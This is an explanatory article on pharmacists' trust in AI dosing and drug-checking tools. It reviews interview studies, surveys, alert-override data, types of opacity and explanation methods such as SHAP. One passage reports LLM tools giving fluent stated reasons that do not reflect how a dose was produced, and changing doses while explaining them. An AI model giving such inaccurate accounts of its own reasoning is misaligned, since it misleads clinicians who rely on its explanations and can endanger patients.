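# Why pharmacists distrust opaque AI drug recommendations, and what builds trust

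## How AI drug recommendations reach a pharmacist, and what makes them opaque

Clinical decision support is software that advises health professionals about a particular patient or prescription. In pharmacies, it checks doses, looks for harmful drug interactions and supports the choice of antibiotics. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote down. Newer ones use machine learning models, which developers fit to the records of past patients or to photographs of pills. The model's advice may be a dose, a warning, or "accept" or "reject" for a filled bottle. Often the advice is opaque, meaning that it comes without any indication of its basis, and the pharmacist has to decide whether to act on it without knowing how the model produced it.

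### Where pharmacists meet the advice

Some AI recommendations concern dosing. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, hospital policy lets pharmacists select and monitor vancomycin treatment on their own authority. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, has a narrow safe range because too much can injure the kidneys and too little leaves the infection alive and encourages resistance. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, interviewed 13 pharmacists there who care for critically ill patients. Eight needed up to ten minutes to work out a dose for a new patient, and five needed 11 to 20. An AI system can propose the dose and how often to give it at this step.

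Pharmacists also review orders that someone else has written, and the advice they get at this stage is usually an alert. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder whose doctor had prescribed potassium. The prescribing system raised a high-severity alert because the order exceeded the usual daily maximum and frequency. The order was appropriate because the child was losing potassium in the urine, but the rule behind the alert did not account for the disorder. Developers have begun to try large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in prose, for this kind of review. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested one for medication safety across 12 clinical specialties.

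Checking a filled bottle is a different task because it concerns only whether the tablets match the label, not whether the drug suits the patient. Before a medicine leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist compares the tablets in the bottle with a reference picture of the drug named on the label. An AI system for this job identifies the tablets from a photograph and recommends accepting or rejecting the bottle.

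Some of the best experiments with pharmacists concern this check, including Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, and Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. In these experiments, every bottle has a known right answer, and the pharmacist can look at the tablets herself. A vancomycin dose is harder to check, because experts may disagree about it and the blood level that tests it comes a day or two later. Findings from the bottle check should therefore be applied to dosing only with caution.

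### One patient, several kinds of system

How much a pharmacist can see of the steps behind a recommendation depends first on the kind of software. For example, a 61-year-old man who weighs 68 kg might need vancomycin and have a serum creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so his high level suggests poor kidney function.

A pharmacist can apply a fixed dosing rule with arithmetic alone. *Optimizing Initial Vancomycin Dosing in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning Approach* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the guideline dose for serious infections with resistant staphylococci as 15 to 20 mg per kilogram every 8 to 12 hours. For this man, who weighs 68 kg, each dose would be 1,020 to 1,360 mg. Weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so hospital rules such as the Mayo Clinic's also set the interval by creatinine clearance, an estimate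 of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. The common Cockcroft-Gault equation for men is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). His result is (140 − 61) × 68 ÷ (72 × 2.3), or about 32 mL per minute, which calls for a longer gap between doses. A pharmacist can redo each step and see which one does not fit the patient.

Pharmacokinetic models use equations to describe how a drug moves through the body. The simplest treats the body as a single container, which the drug leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in dosing software with mathematically verified safety, builds on this model partly because clinicians can interpret it. Once drug levels have settled, the patient's exposure over 24 hours (the area under the concentration curve, or AUC) equals the daily dose divided by his clearance of the drug. Guidelines aim for an AUC of 400 to 600 mg·h/L.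 If the man clears vancomycin from 2 litres of blood an hour, 1,000 mg a day gives an AUC of 500. The unadjusted rule's dose of 1,020 mg every 12 hours gives an AUC of 1,020, far above the range.

Clearance is the hard part to know, and many hospitals estimate it with Bayesian software. The software starts with average values from a published patient population and adjusts them to the individual patient as blood results come in. In *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients*, a pharmacist entered age, sex, weight, height, creatinine, past doses and measured levels into one commercial product, InsightRX Nova. Even methods that a pharmacist can follow may disagree. Alghamdi (2026), in *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*, found that decisions based on the trough (the lowest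 level, just before the next dose) agreed with Bayesian recommendations for 26 of 52 patients. A pharmacist's disagreement with a computed dose does not prove that either is wrong.

A learned prediction model can work without the equations. Lee and colleagues trained one on data from patients at a hospital in Seoul. It takes seven inputs: age, body mass index, blood glucose, blood urea nitrogen, estimated kidney filtration, haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) and the proposed daily dose per kilogram. It then predicts, yes or no, whether that dose will bring the AUC into range. The pharmacist can try several doses for the 61-year-old and see how the prediction changes, and the web version also lists doses predicted to reach the range. She cannot trace a physiological link between his glucose and his vancomycin dose, because the model contains only a boundary fitted between acceptable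 and unacceptable doses in past patients. Other models use much more of the patient's record. *Nephrocast-V* predicts the trough two days ahead from vital signs, other illnesses, laboratory results and earlier doses, about as accurately as a pharmacist using Bayesian software.

An LLM can supply a dose, an equation and a justification in one answer. The case of the 61-year-old comes from a test by Shiferaw, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, in which they asked ChatGPT how to manage his vancomycin. One answer included the Cockcroft-Gault equation and gave his clearance as 36.3 mL per minute. The researchers entered the same numbers into a calculator and got 32.6. The model was GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so the error is weak evidence about current systems.

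More recent work shows that LLM tools can also give different answers to the same question. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested free versions of six LLM tools between July and September 2025, using three cases of kidney failure and two other antibiotics, cefepime and meropenem. When one investigator repeated the same prompt to the same tool, the recommended daily dose sometimes stayed the same and sometimes varied by as much as 1,000% of the lowest value.

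Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random an LLM's choice of words is. *Leveraging ChatGPT for Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (2026) gave a small model, gpt-4o-mini, the dosing formula and a Bayesian estimate of clearance for each of 1,000 simulated patients. Its answers were more consistent at a low temperature. The LLM's doses put 71.5% of patients in the target AUC range, compared with 25.5% on a fixed dose, but by the LLM's own calculation 98.8% should have been in range. Errors in the clearance estimate were larger among the patients who were out of range, and a pharmacist who checked only the LLM's arithmetic would not have found those errors.

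### Four kinds of opacity

Like many researchers, Tsai and colleagues use "black box" for AI systems that give little insight into their predictions. The term covers at least four situations, which need different remedies.

A model may be too complex to follow. *DeepTDM*, which predicts a series of vancomycin levels in intensive care, joins three neural-network modules. Someone who had all the code and every fitted parameter would still struggle to explain in clinical terms why the prediction for one patient was high. Publishing the code therefore does not help the pharmacist much. Explanation methods are meant to help by summarising what drove an output.

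A tool can also be opaque because its supplier withholds the method, even when the method is simple. Two of the six tools that Hambrick and colleagues tested, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, did not disclose which version of the software produced an answer, so a hospital using them cannot tell whether last year's test results still apply. Suppliers can remedy this kind of opacity through disclosure. InsightRX Nova, for example, is commercial software that uses published population models.

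Sometimes the reasons for a recommendation exist but the screen doesn't show them, which a better display can fix. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists saw a recommended dose without its rationale, and several said this was why they kept their own dose. However, a version that a study calls a "black box" may still show some of the reasons, so it is important to check what participants saw. In the bottle-check trial by Tsai and colleagues, the "black box" version showed whether the tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and lacked only a plot of the AI's uncertainty.

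LLMs add a form of opacity that is easy to mistake for transparency, because their fluent written reasons may not reflect how the answer arose. Hambrick and colleagues asked each tool to explain its dose, and sometimes the tool changed the dose while explaining it. In one answer, about a 10 kg child on continuous dialysis, Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear her blood and took further values from a published model. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day without showing how it reached that figure, and converted its own dose into the wrong units. The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of that weight. Mismatches like these show that the stated reasons don't fully account for the answer. But a coherent explanation doesn't show that they do, because the researchers, like any pharmacist, could see only the text. Pharmacists can guard against this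 by checking the dose against an independent source, however well the explanation reads.

One product can have several of these faults. A department that asks its supplier for "more explanation" may get a paragraph of generated text when it needed the version number.

### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Opacity matters because it forces people to rely on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers on pharmacy AI still draw on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent", which may be a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

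A pharmacist relies on a recommendation when she acts on it. Trust influences whether she does, but so do workload, lack of time and her confidence in her own skill. *Trust Us* adds perceived risk, which people weigh against their attitude toward the tool before they form an intention to rely on it. A pharmacist may think well of a dosing tool but follow it only for a drug for which dosing errors do little harm, and reject its recommendation for vancomycin. Checking an answer also does not imply distrust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no detectable correlation between trusting the chatbot and double-checking it (r = 0.01). Each measure was a single self-reported item, so the survey could have missed a weak link.

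"Acceptance" can mean different things. *Would they accept it?*, an interview study with doctors and pharmacists about a vancomycin dosing service, uses it for willingness to use the service at all. Elsewhere it means following a particular recommendation. Even this narrower meaning includes following both good and bad advice. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the advice was right as well as what the pharmacist did.

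| | Pharmacist follows the advice | Pharmacist refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate, if her own judgement is sound |

Kim and colleagues built a set of 100 bottles, 24 of which held the wrong drug. The AI rejected 22 of those and approved two. It approved 60 of the 76 correct bottles and rejected 16. It was therefore right about 82% of the bottles, though Tsai and colleagues give 79% when describing a trial of the same design. A pharmacist who follows a mistaken approval sends out the wrong drug, whereas one who follows a mistaken rejection only has to sort out a bottle that was fine. But overruling a correct rejection also sends out the wrong drug, so relying too little on the AI can also be dangerous.

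Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation against one's own knowledge or the evidence at hand, and it leads people to over-rely on automation. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation had failed. In a pharmacy, the bias can also occur when the system gives no alert. The Pharmaceutical Journal warns that staff may read the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is safe.

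In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people abandon a system after seeing it err, even when it performs better than a human. Tsai and colleagues cite experiments outside pharmacy, by Dietvorst and others, in which participants lost confidence in an algorithm after an error although it had clearly outperformed people. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in 30 pharmacists, whose trust fell more after an AI error than it rose after a success. The study measured trust ratings, not whether the pharmacists abandoned the AI. Even accurate systems make errors that could reduce trust. Before the researchers added errors for the trial, the pill model was 98.46% accurate, which means it was wrong on about 15 of every 1,000 bottles. Algorithm aversion is not universal, however. Pyae notes other experiments, on numerical predictions, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than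 to a human's.

The aim for a pharmacy department is therefore appropriate reliance: pharmacists follow the advice when it is right and use their own judgement when it is wrong. Jonker and Tielman point out that researchers have no single definition of appropriate trust, which is one reason to define the aim by what pharmacists do. Maximum trust would not achieve this aim, because a pharmacist who followed the AI on all 100 of Kim and colleagues' bottles would release two wrong drugs and hold back 16 right ones. One who ignored it would miss 22 correct warnings. Lee and See add that people can trust particular functions of a system as well as the whole system. A pharmacist may rightly rely on dose alerts for routine adult prescriptions and still, after looking into the case, override the alert for the child who is losing potassium and allow the dose the doctor ordered.

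## Finding out why pharmacists refuse the advice

To reduce mistaken refusals, a pharmacy department first needs to know why pharmacists refuse the advice. The most detailed record of their reasons comes from the Mayo Clinic, where in March and April 2020 Liu and colleagues interviewed critical care pharmacists about a vancomycin dosing system.

### The Mayo Clinic interviews

Liu and colleagues had built the system themselves to propose a dose and dosing interval from the patient's data. They recruited 15 pharmacists, 13 of whom completed an interview. Each worked through eight cases modelled on real patients, making 104 decisions in all. For each case, the pharmacist first recommended a dose. The interviewer then revealed the system's dose and asked whether the pharmacist would change their recommendation.

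The pharmacist's dose differed from the system's in 88 of the 104 cases (85%). It was lower in 40 of them and higher in 48, so pharmacists were not consistently more cautious or bolder than the software. In 69 of the 88 (78%), the pharmacist kept the original dose. In the other 19, the pharmacist was willing to change it, mainly because the system's dose was already close, so pharmacists tended to reject the advice when it called for a larger change.

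Nine of these 13 pharmacists agreed that the tool could improve their dosing decisions and said they would use it, although nine of the 13 were neutral on whether they would perform better with it. Several said they would check their own work if the tool's recommendation differed greatly from theirs.

Their reasons for keeping their own dose fall into five groups, which overlap a little.

Some pharmacists would not change a dose without knowing which factors had led the system to classify it as too high or too low. One wanted the reasons in case the system had detected something that pharmacists were overlooking. Another asked for the expected half-life, peak, trough and AUC under both doses, which would have let her compare the two plans on the same measures.

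Others thought the system lacked clinical data. One would not lower the dose until the laboratory had identified the bacteria. Another wanted a higher dose because the infection was in a knee joint, where it is harder to deliver enough of the drug. A third said laboratory numbers mean little until someone has matched them to the patient's condition.

A related complaint was that the system ignored change over time. Creatinine lags behind kidney function, so if a patient's blood pressure drops today, the resulting kidney damage may not appear in the blood test for another day or two. One pharmacist described starting with an aggressive dose and then checking creatinine, urine output and drug levels closely. A dose computed from a single set of values gives a pharmacist who works this way only part of the information they need.

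Pharmacists also wanted to know the probability that their own dose would be too high or too low. They disagreed on how high that probability would have to be before they changed the dose. One might have changed it at a 70% chance of overdosing, while another would have wanted 95%.

Finally, some pharmacists were confident in their own dose. One said that "no amount of computer" could have persuaded him otherwise. A remark about vial sizes fits none of the five groups. Pharmacists sometimes round a dose to avoid wasting part of a vial, so they will adjust some doses proposed by a model that does not account for vial sizes.

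### What the refusals prove

Liu and colleagues conclude that pharmacists refused the recommendations mainly because of their "black-box nature". Their design cannot establish this, because every pharmacist saw the dose without a rationale. To show that opacity caused the refusals, they would have needed a second group who saw the same doses with reasons and refused them less often. A pharmacist who has already decided on a dose can truthfully say that the system didn't explain its disagreement, but still keep her dose after hearing the explanation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their questions may have been leading.

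The order of events may also have mattered. Each pharmacist had stated a dose aloud to an interviewer before seeing the system's, so accepting the advice meant reversing a professional judgement in front of that interviewer. Pharmacists who saw the system's dose first might have accepted it more often, whether or not it was right.

The study also does not show that the pharmacists were mistaken. The cases included no correct dose or later blood level to check their decisions against. Nine pharmacists mainly used the Cockcroft-Gault equation and the other four used different formulas, so they would probably have disagreed with one another about some of the eight patients.

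When asked in the same interviews how often they need to change the vancomycin dose a doctor has entered, eight of the 13 pharmacists said 70% to 80% of the time, and three gave a higher figure. They rejected the system's dose in 66% of all 104 cases. This comparison is rough because it sets the pharmacists' estimates of their daily work against their answers to eight selected cases, but it gives no sign that they treated the software more harshly than they treat doctors.

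The pharmacists had heard that the system performed very well overall, but got no details about the model's features. This general assurance was evidently not enough to persuade most of them. It is unknown whether it had any effect, because every group heard it.

Several of the pharmacists' stated reasons for refusing would also still apply if the system explained its advice. If it had listed its inputs for the patient with the infected knee, and the site of infection was not among them, the pharmacist would have had a better reason to refuse. The explanation would have made reliance on the system more appropriate, although it would not have raised the department's acceptance rate.

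### A model that pharmacists distrusted and still used

A second hospital study shows that pharmacists can want a tool without trusting its individual outputs. *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (Hogue, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a model for identifying unusual medication orders at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montréal. A journal version, *Pharmacists’ perceptions of a machine learning model*, was published in 2021.

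The model is a neural network that compresses the list of a patient's drugs into a short code and then rebuilds the list from that code. The researchers trained it on ten years of the hospital's own orders, so it rebuilds common combinations well. A drug that it fails to rebuild counts as atypical for that patient. To score the whole list, the model also compresses the rebuilt version and measures how much the two codes differ. Its input includes each drug and its form, such as tablet or syrup, but not the dose, route or frequency, and it gives no clinical reason for its scores.

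Twenty-five pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical before seeing the model's output. The model flagged 470 orders, and the pharmacists had rated 166 of those as atypical, a precision of 35%. They had rated 631 orders as atypical in all, so the model found 26% of them. It did better on whole medication lists, which counted as atypical if the pharmacist had rated at least one order in them as atypical. Of the lists the model flagged, 49% were atypical by this measure, and it found 75% of all the atypical lists.

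In focus groups that Hogue and colleagues held with 15 of the pharmacists, participants said they lacked trust in the predictions for single orders. They were still content to use them as a safeguard against missing something, and they found the model useful for deciding which patients to look at first. Nine of the 15 preferred the order predictions to the list predictions, without knowing that the list predictions were more accurate. Unlike a list prediction, an order prediction points to a particular drug, so the pharmacist doesn't have to search for the problem.

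The contrast with the Mayo Clinic is probably due in large part to the task. A flag on an order prompts the pharmacist to look again at something she was going to review anyway, and a false alarm takes up only a moment of her time. Accepting a vancomycin dose means giving up her own decision about a sick patient. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but the difference in stakes would explain why opacity seemed to matter less in Montréal.

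Pharmacists can be content with a safeguard that works poorly. The model missed about three-quarters of the orders that pharmacists found atypical, so a pharmacist could not safely relax just because it raised no flag.

The Montréal pharmacists also changed their minds. Before they saw the model's predictions, their ratings conflicted with the predictions on 267 of 1,356 lists. When they were shown the predictions and asked whether they agreed, they disagreed on only 171. Measured precision rose from 49% to 66%, although the model had not changed. Either the predictions had helped the pharmacists notice real oddities, or the pharmacists had deferred to the model. The study cannot show which, because it judged correctness only by the pharmacists' own opinions, and some of them said they may have rated how appropriate an order was rather than how usual. A department that scores its system by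 agreement with staff will have the same problem.

### Alerts with visible reasons

Clinicians override most rule-based drug alerts, even though these usually name the interacting drugs or the limit that the dose exceeds. This is rough evidence that opacity is not the main reason clinicians refuse advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, covers 23 studies with override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For dose alerts, the range was 82% to 96.8%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) also report high override rates for interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. They add that researchers have no consistent way to measure alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts.

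Most of these studies concern doctors, who see the alerts while prescribing. A good source on pharmacists is *End-users feedback and perceptions* (Quintens, Peetermans and colleagues, 2022), a study of a service at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium that checks prescriptions against rules drawn from guidelines. A pharmacist reviews each alert using a flowchart and writes to the doctor only if the alert matters for that patient. All 16 pharmacists who ran the service found the flowcharts clear. Even so, they turned only 12,688 (15.4%) of the 82,456 alerts they reviewed in 2019 and 2020 into recommendations, and set aside the rest although they could see the reasoning. Their two main complaints were the number of irrelevant alerts and lack of time.

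In an earlier version of the service, only 8.1% of alerts led to a recommendation. That share nearly doubled after the hospital connected the rules to live patient records and gave them more criteria. The hospital also changed the range of rules, so the added data alone does not explain the increase. Still, the comparison suggests that a system wastes less of the pharmacist's attention when it has more information about the patient.

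Irrelevant alerts are a common complaint elsewhere. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases. In a study reported by Drug Topics (2026), pharmacists were frustrated by excessive alerts of little clinical relevance. An explanation cannot make such an alert relevant, though it can help a pharmacist dismiss it faster.

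A high override rate does not by itself show whether clinicians are dismissing irrelevant alerts or ignoring valid warnings. In the 2020 review, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 74.4% to 97.1% of alerts about kidney function, and between 27% and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate.

Acceptance also depends on how hard the system makes it to refuse. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital assigned levels by type of problem, so some of the gap reflects how serious the problems were. But a department could still raise its acceptance rate without persuading anyone,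 by making alerts mandatory.

Rule-based alerts show that visible reasons are not enough, and that clinicians will still refuse advice from a system that is often irrelevant, however open it is. They don't show that reasons are useless, because clinicians might override even more alerts if the text gave no reason, and because the alerts differ from AI doses in volume, quality and timing.

### Is there a general distrust of AI?

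A pharmacist may refuse a recommended dose because something about it looks wrong, or because she distrusts AI whatever it proposes. These reasons need different remedies, since better clinical data would do little to persuade someone who distrusts AI in general. Surveys are the usual way to look for general distrust, and they show mixed feelings more than hostility.

The Royal College of Pharmacy, the British professional body, surveyed pharmacists between 16 and 30 March 2026. Krol (2026), in *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*, reported that almost three-quarters of respondents had some concern about AI in pharmacy practice, while 49% felt positive about it, so at least a fifth must have been both concerned and positive. The survey had only 141 respondents, all volunteers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight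 percentage points, and volunteers may hold stronger views than their colleagues. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* reported that 90 of the respondents (63.8%) had used AI.

An American survey from autumn 2023 was much larger, with 1,363 practising pharmacists. *Majority of pharmacists expect AI to reduce pharmacy jobs*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 34.9% had some degree of distrust, while 64.1% thought AI could make them more effective. Drug Topics (2025) reports what appear to be the same answers in more detail: 38.2% had moderate trust, 25.9% some distrust and 9% considerable distrust. More than half had come across incorrect information from an AI system, which is a sensible reason for caution. However, only 38.7% had used AI at all, and the tools they named most often were LLMs. Their answers are therefore weak evidence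 of how pharmacists view dosing software, and the LLMs of 2023 are long out of date.

A 2026 study from China, *Beyond willingness* (Xie, Song and colleagues), comes closer to the decision support that hospitals use. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 400 hospital pharmacists between April and August 2025 and analysed 338 valid replies, or 84.5%, although the paper gives an effective response rate of 79.33%. They asked how much pharmacists expected AI decision support to improve their work, how easy they found it, how much they trusted it and how risky they thought it was. They then estimated how strongly each answer was associated with the intention to use such a system, holding the other answers constant.

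| Factor | Standardised coefficient for intention to use |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit to one's work | 0.308 |
| Influence of colleagues and managers | 0.290 (not statistically significant, p = 0.053) |
| Ease of use | 0.274 |
| Trust in the technology | 0.252 |
| Perceived risk, including unclear liability | −0.164 |

Pharmacists whose trust was one standard deviation higher scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on intention (coefficient = 0.252). Trust matters in this model, but no more than usefulness or ease of use. The effects of these factors are also hard to separate, because pharmacists who trusted the technology tended to expect more benefit from it (r = 0.645).

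Xie and colleagues recommend more transparent algorithms, but they did not test whether transparency changes anything. They treat trust as a combination of transparency, usability and reliability, so we cannot tell from the coefficient which of these matters. The pharmacists also answered every question in one sitting, so a good mood could have made all their answers more favourable. The sample included few pharmacists who had rejected AI decision support outright, since 57% used it at least three times a week and fewer than 5% had never used it.

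All three surveys measured attitudes or intentions, and none recorded whether a pharmacist followed a particular piece of advice. Attitudes and behavior can differ widely. At the Mayo Clinic, most pharmacists said they would use the system, then kept their own dose in most of the cases where it disagreed. In Montréal, pharmacists distrusted the order predictions but wanted them anyway. A minority of pharmacists do have a general distrust, roughly a third in the American survey, and individuals differ in how readily they trust automation. But general distrust is a poor explanation for most of the refusals that researchers have examined closely. Pharmacists usually pointed to something about the patient, the advice or the working day. A department should look for those causes before campaigning to improve attitudes.

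### Recording reasons for refusal

Most pharmacy software already asks for a reason when someone overrides an alert, but the answers often don't explain the decision. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts* examined nine outpatient pharmacies of one American health system, where 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in three months, or about 1,270 each. For 89.4% of the overrides, the recorded response was only "Clinician Reviewed". Of the overridden interaction alerts, 1.2% had a reason in free text. Doctors' records have similar gaps. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

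A longer menu of reasons does not solve the problem. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding an alert, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. The department can learn the doctor's plan from this answer, but not whether the alert was wrong, badly timed, or correct and worth keeping.

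Quintens and colleagues got better answers in Leuven by telephoning doctors who had not acted on a pharmacist's recommendation within 48 hours. Over five months, one of the researchers discussed 209 such recommendations with doctors in training. In 132 cases the cause was workload or the working environment, and often the doctor had not noticed the message or had forgotten it. Thirty doctors named a clinical factor, 16 thought the recommendation had little relevance, and 11 did not want to alter a colleague's prescription. Of 187 recommendations followed up after the call, doctors accepted 124 (66.3%). A call from a pharmacist puts pressure on the doctor, and "I was busy" is an easy answer, so the true share of disagreement may be higher. Still, many of the "refusals" in the hospital's records were not deliberate.

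In nine of the 30 clinical objections, the rule or the pharmacist's flowchart already covered the factor the doctor named, such as active bleeding or a move to palliative care. A new rule would not have helped in those cases. The department would have needed to find out why the existing rule or flowchart had not worked. For example, nobody may have entered the bleeding in the record.

These findings suggest a short procedure for a pharmacy department.

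1. Separate refusals from advice that nobody read. The software should log whether the pharmacist opened the recommendation, and only opened advice should count as refused.
2. Ask for one reason from a short list, with room for a few words, and leave out any option such as "reviewed". Where the volume is high, ask about a random sample of refusals, so that pharmacists do not learn to click the first item.
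3. Store the pharmacist's dose, the system's dose and the software version with the reason.
4. Within two days, have a colleague talk to the pharmacist about some of the sampled cases, to see whether the recorded reason holds up.
5. Have a second pharmacist judge both doses without knowing which came from the system, using later blood levels where they exist.

The fifth step is there because a good reason can accompany a bad decision. A pharmacist may be right that the system ignored the culture result and still have chosen the worse dose. The list itself can be short, provided that each entry leads to a different action:

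| Reason the pharmacist selects | What the department does |
|---|---|
| I cannot see why the system recommends this | Show the inputs and the reasoning, or the predicted drug levels under both doses |
| It lacks a fact about this patient | Supply the missing data, or state on screen that the system does not use it |
| The patient's condition is changing | Include trends, and recalculate when new results arrive |
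| I cannot tell how risky my own dose is | Show the estimated chance of overshooting and of falling short |
| I am confident in my own dose | Compare both doses with the later blood level and give the pharmacist the result |
| The advice does not matter for this patient | Narrow the rule or switch it off |
| It was impractical or came at a bad time | Round doses to vial sizes, or change where and when the advice appears |

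The last row may also explain why some pharmacists never open the advice. Mayo Clinic pharmacists asked for the tool inside the ordering screen because they did not want to click through another program. In *Implementation and Usability of a Medication Decision Support Tool Among Hospital Pharmacists*, a separate login and time pressure during ward rounds made a different tool less usable. The department should therefore read this row together with the count of unopened recommendations from the first step.

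## Choosing what reasons to show with a recommendation

Among the Mayo Clinic pharmacists who wanted reasons for a vancomycin dose, some asked about the deciding factors and another asked about predicted drug levels. A pharmacist may also want to know which guideline supports the dose, or how the dose would change if this morning's creatinine is already out of date. An explanation that answers one of these questions well can be useless for the others.

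| Pharmacist's question | What the screen can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts drove this dose? | The model's own equation, or each input's share of the result | Whether the dose is safe |
| What would change it? | The dose recalculated with one input altered | Whether changing that input in the patient would help |
| What drug levels would it produce? | Levels predicted by a pharmacokinetic model, or measured in similar past patients | Whether this patient will respond in the same way |
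| What source supports it? | The passage from the guideline or study, with its date | Whether the passage had any part in producing the dose |

### Models a pharmacist can read directly

Some models need no separate explanation because their calculations are short enough to read. A linear dosing formula adds a fixed number of milligrams for each kilogram of weight and each unit of kidney function. Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, is almost as easy to follow. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Adverse Drug Events in Older Adults*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the records of 7,505 outpatients at a Korean hospital, 366 of whom had an adverse drug event within 90 days. With the other factors held constant, each additional medicine multiplied the odds of an event by 1.095, so five more multiply the odds by 1.095⁵, or about 1.57.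 A pharmacist who finds that figure implausible can dispute it directly.

Pharmacists can also read a pharmacokinetic model and use it to answer the question about drug levels. If the 61-year-old man from the first section again has a clearance of 2 litres an hour, and the drug spreads through an illustrative volume of 50 litres, his body removes 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, of the remaining drug per hour. The half-life is then about 17 hours. If each dose enters the blood immediately, the peak level settles at (dose ÷ volume) ÷ (1 − e^(−0.04 × hours between doses)). The trough is that peak multiplied by e^(−0.04 × hours between doses).

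| | 1,000 mg every 24 hours | 1,020 mg every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 32 mg/L | 54 mg/L |
| Trough | 12 mg/L | 33 mg/L |
| AUC over 24 hours | 500 mg·h/L | 1,020 mg·h/L |

A later blood test will show whether these predictions were right. Their weak point is the clearance estimate. If the man really clears only 1.5 litres an hour, 1,000 mg a day gives an AUC of 667, above the target range. So the screen should show the estimate and whether it comes from his own blood levels or a population average.

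A model designed to be open to inspection may still be hard to follow. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, compared a model of this type, a Bayesian network, with two kinds of explanation that developers add to opaque models. They preferred one of the added explanations, SHAP, because it was simpler.

### Dividing the result among the inputs

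Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks have no short equation to read, so developers often explain them with feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the inputs as the players and the payout as the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

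To calculate the shares, the software starts from the average prediction and adds the patient's values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change it made across all the orders, and the Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

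In a linear model the order makes no difference, so the calculation reduces to one line:

contribution = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

In an invented example, a model recommends 2,000 mg a day for the average patient. The dose rises by 15 mg for each additional unit of kidney clearance and by 10 mg for each additional kilogram of weight. One patient's clearance is 40 units below average, and he weighs 20 kg more than average.

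| Step | Calculation | Effect on daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| Average dose | | 2,000 mg |
| Kidney clearance | 15 × (−40) | −600 mg |
| Weight | 10 × 20 | +200 mg |
| Recommended dose | | 1,600 mg |

The order in which inputs are added matters when they interact. Suppose the model also subtracts 100 mg when a heavy patient has weak kidneys. The reduction appears when the second of these two inputs is added, so averaging over both orders assigns 50 mg of it to each. Kidney clearance now contributes −650 mg and weight +150 mg, and the dose is 1,500 mg.

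The number of orders in which inputs can enter grows quickly, from two for two inputs to 5,040 for the seven in the Seoul vancomycin model, and many models have far more inputs. Software therefore uses shortcuts, and *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists separate versions of SHAP for linear models, tree-based models and neural networks.

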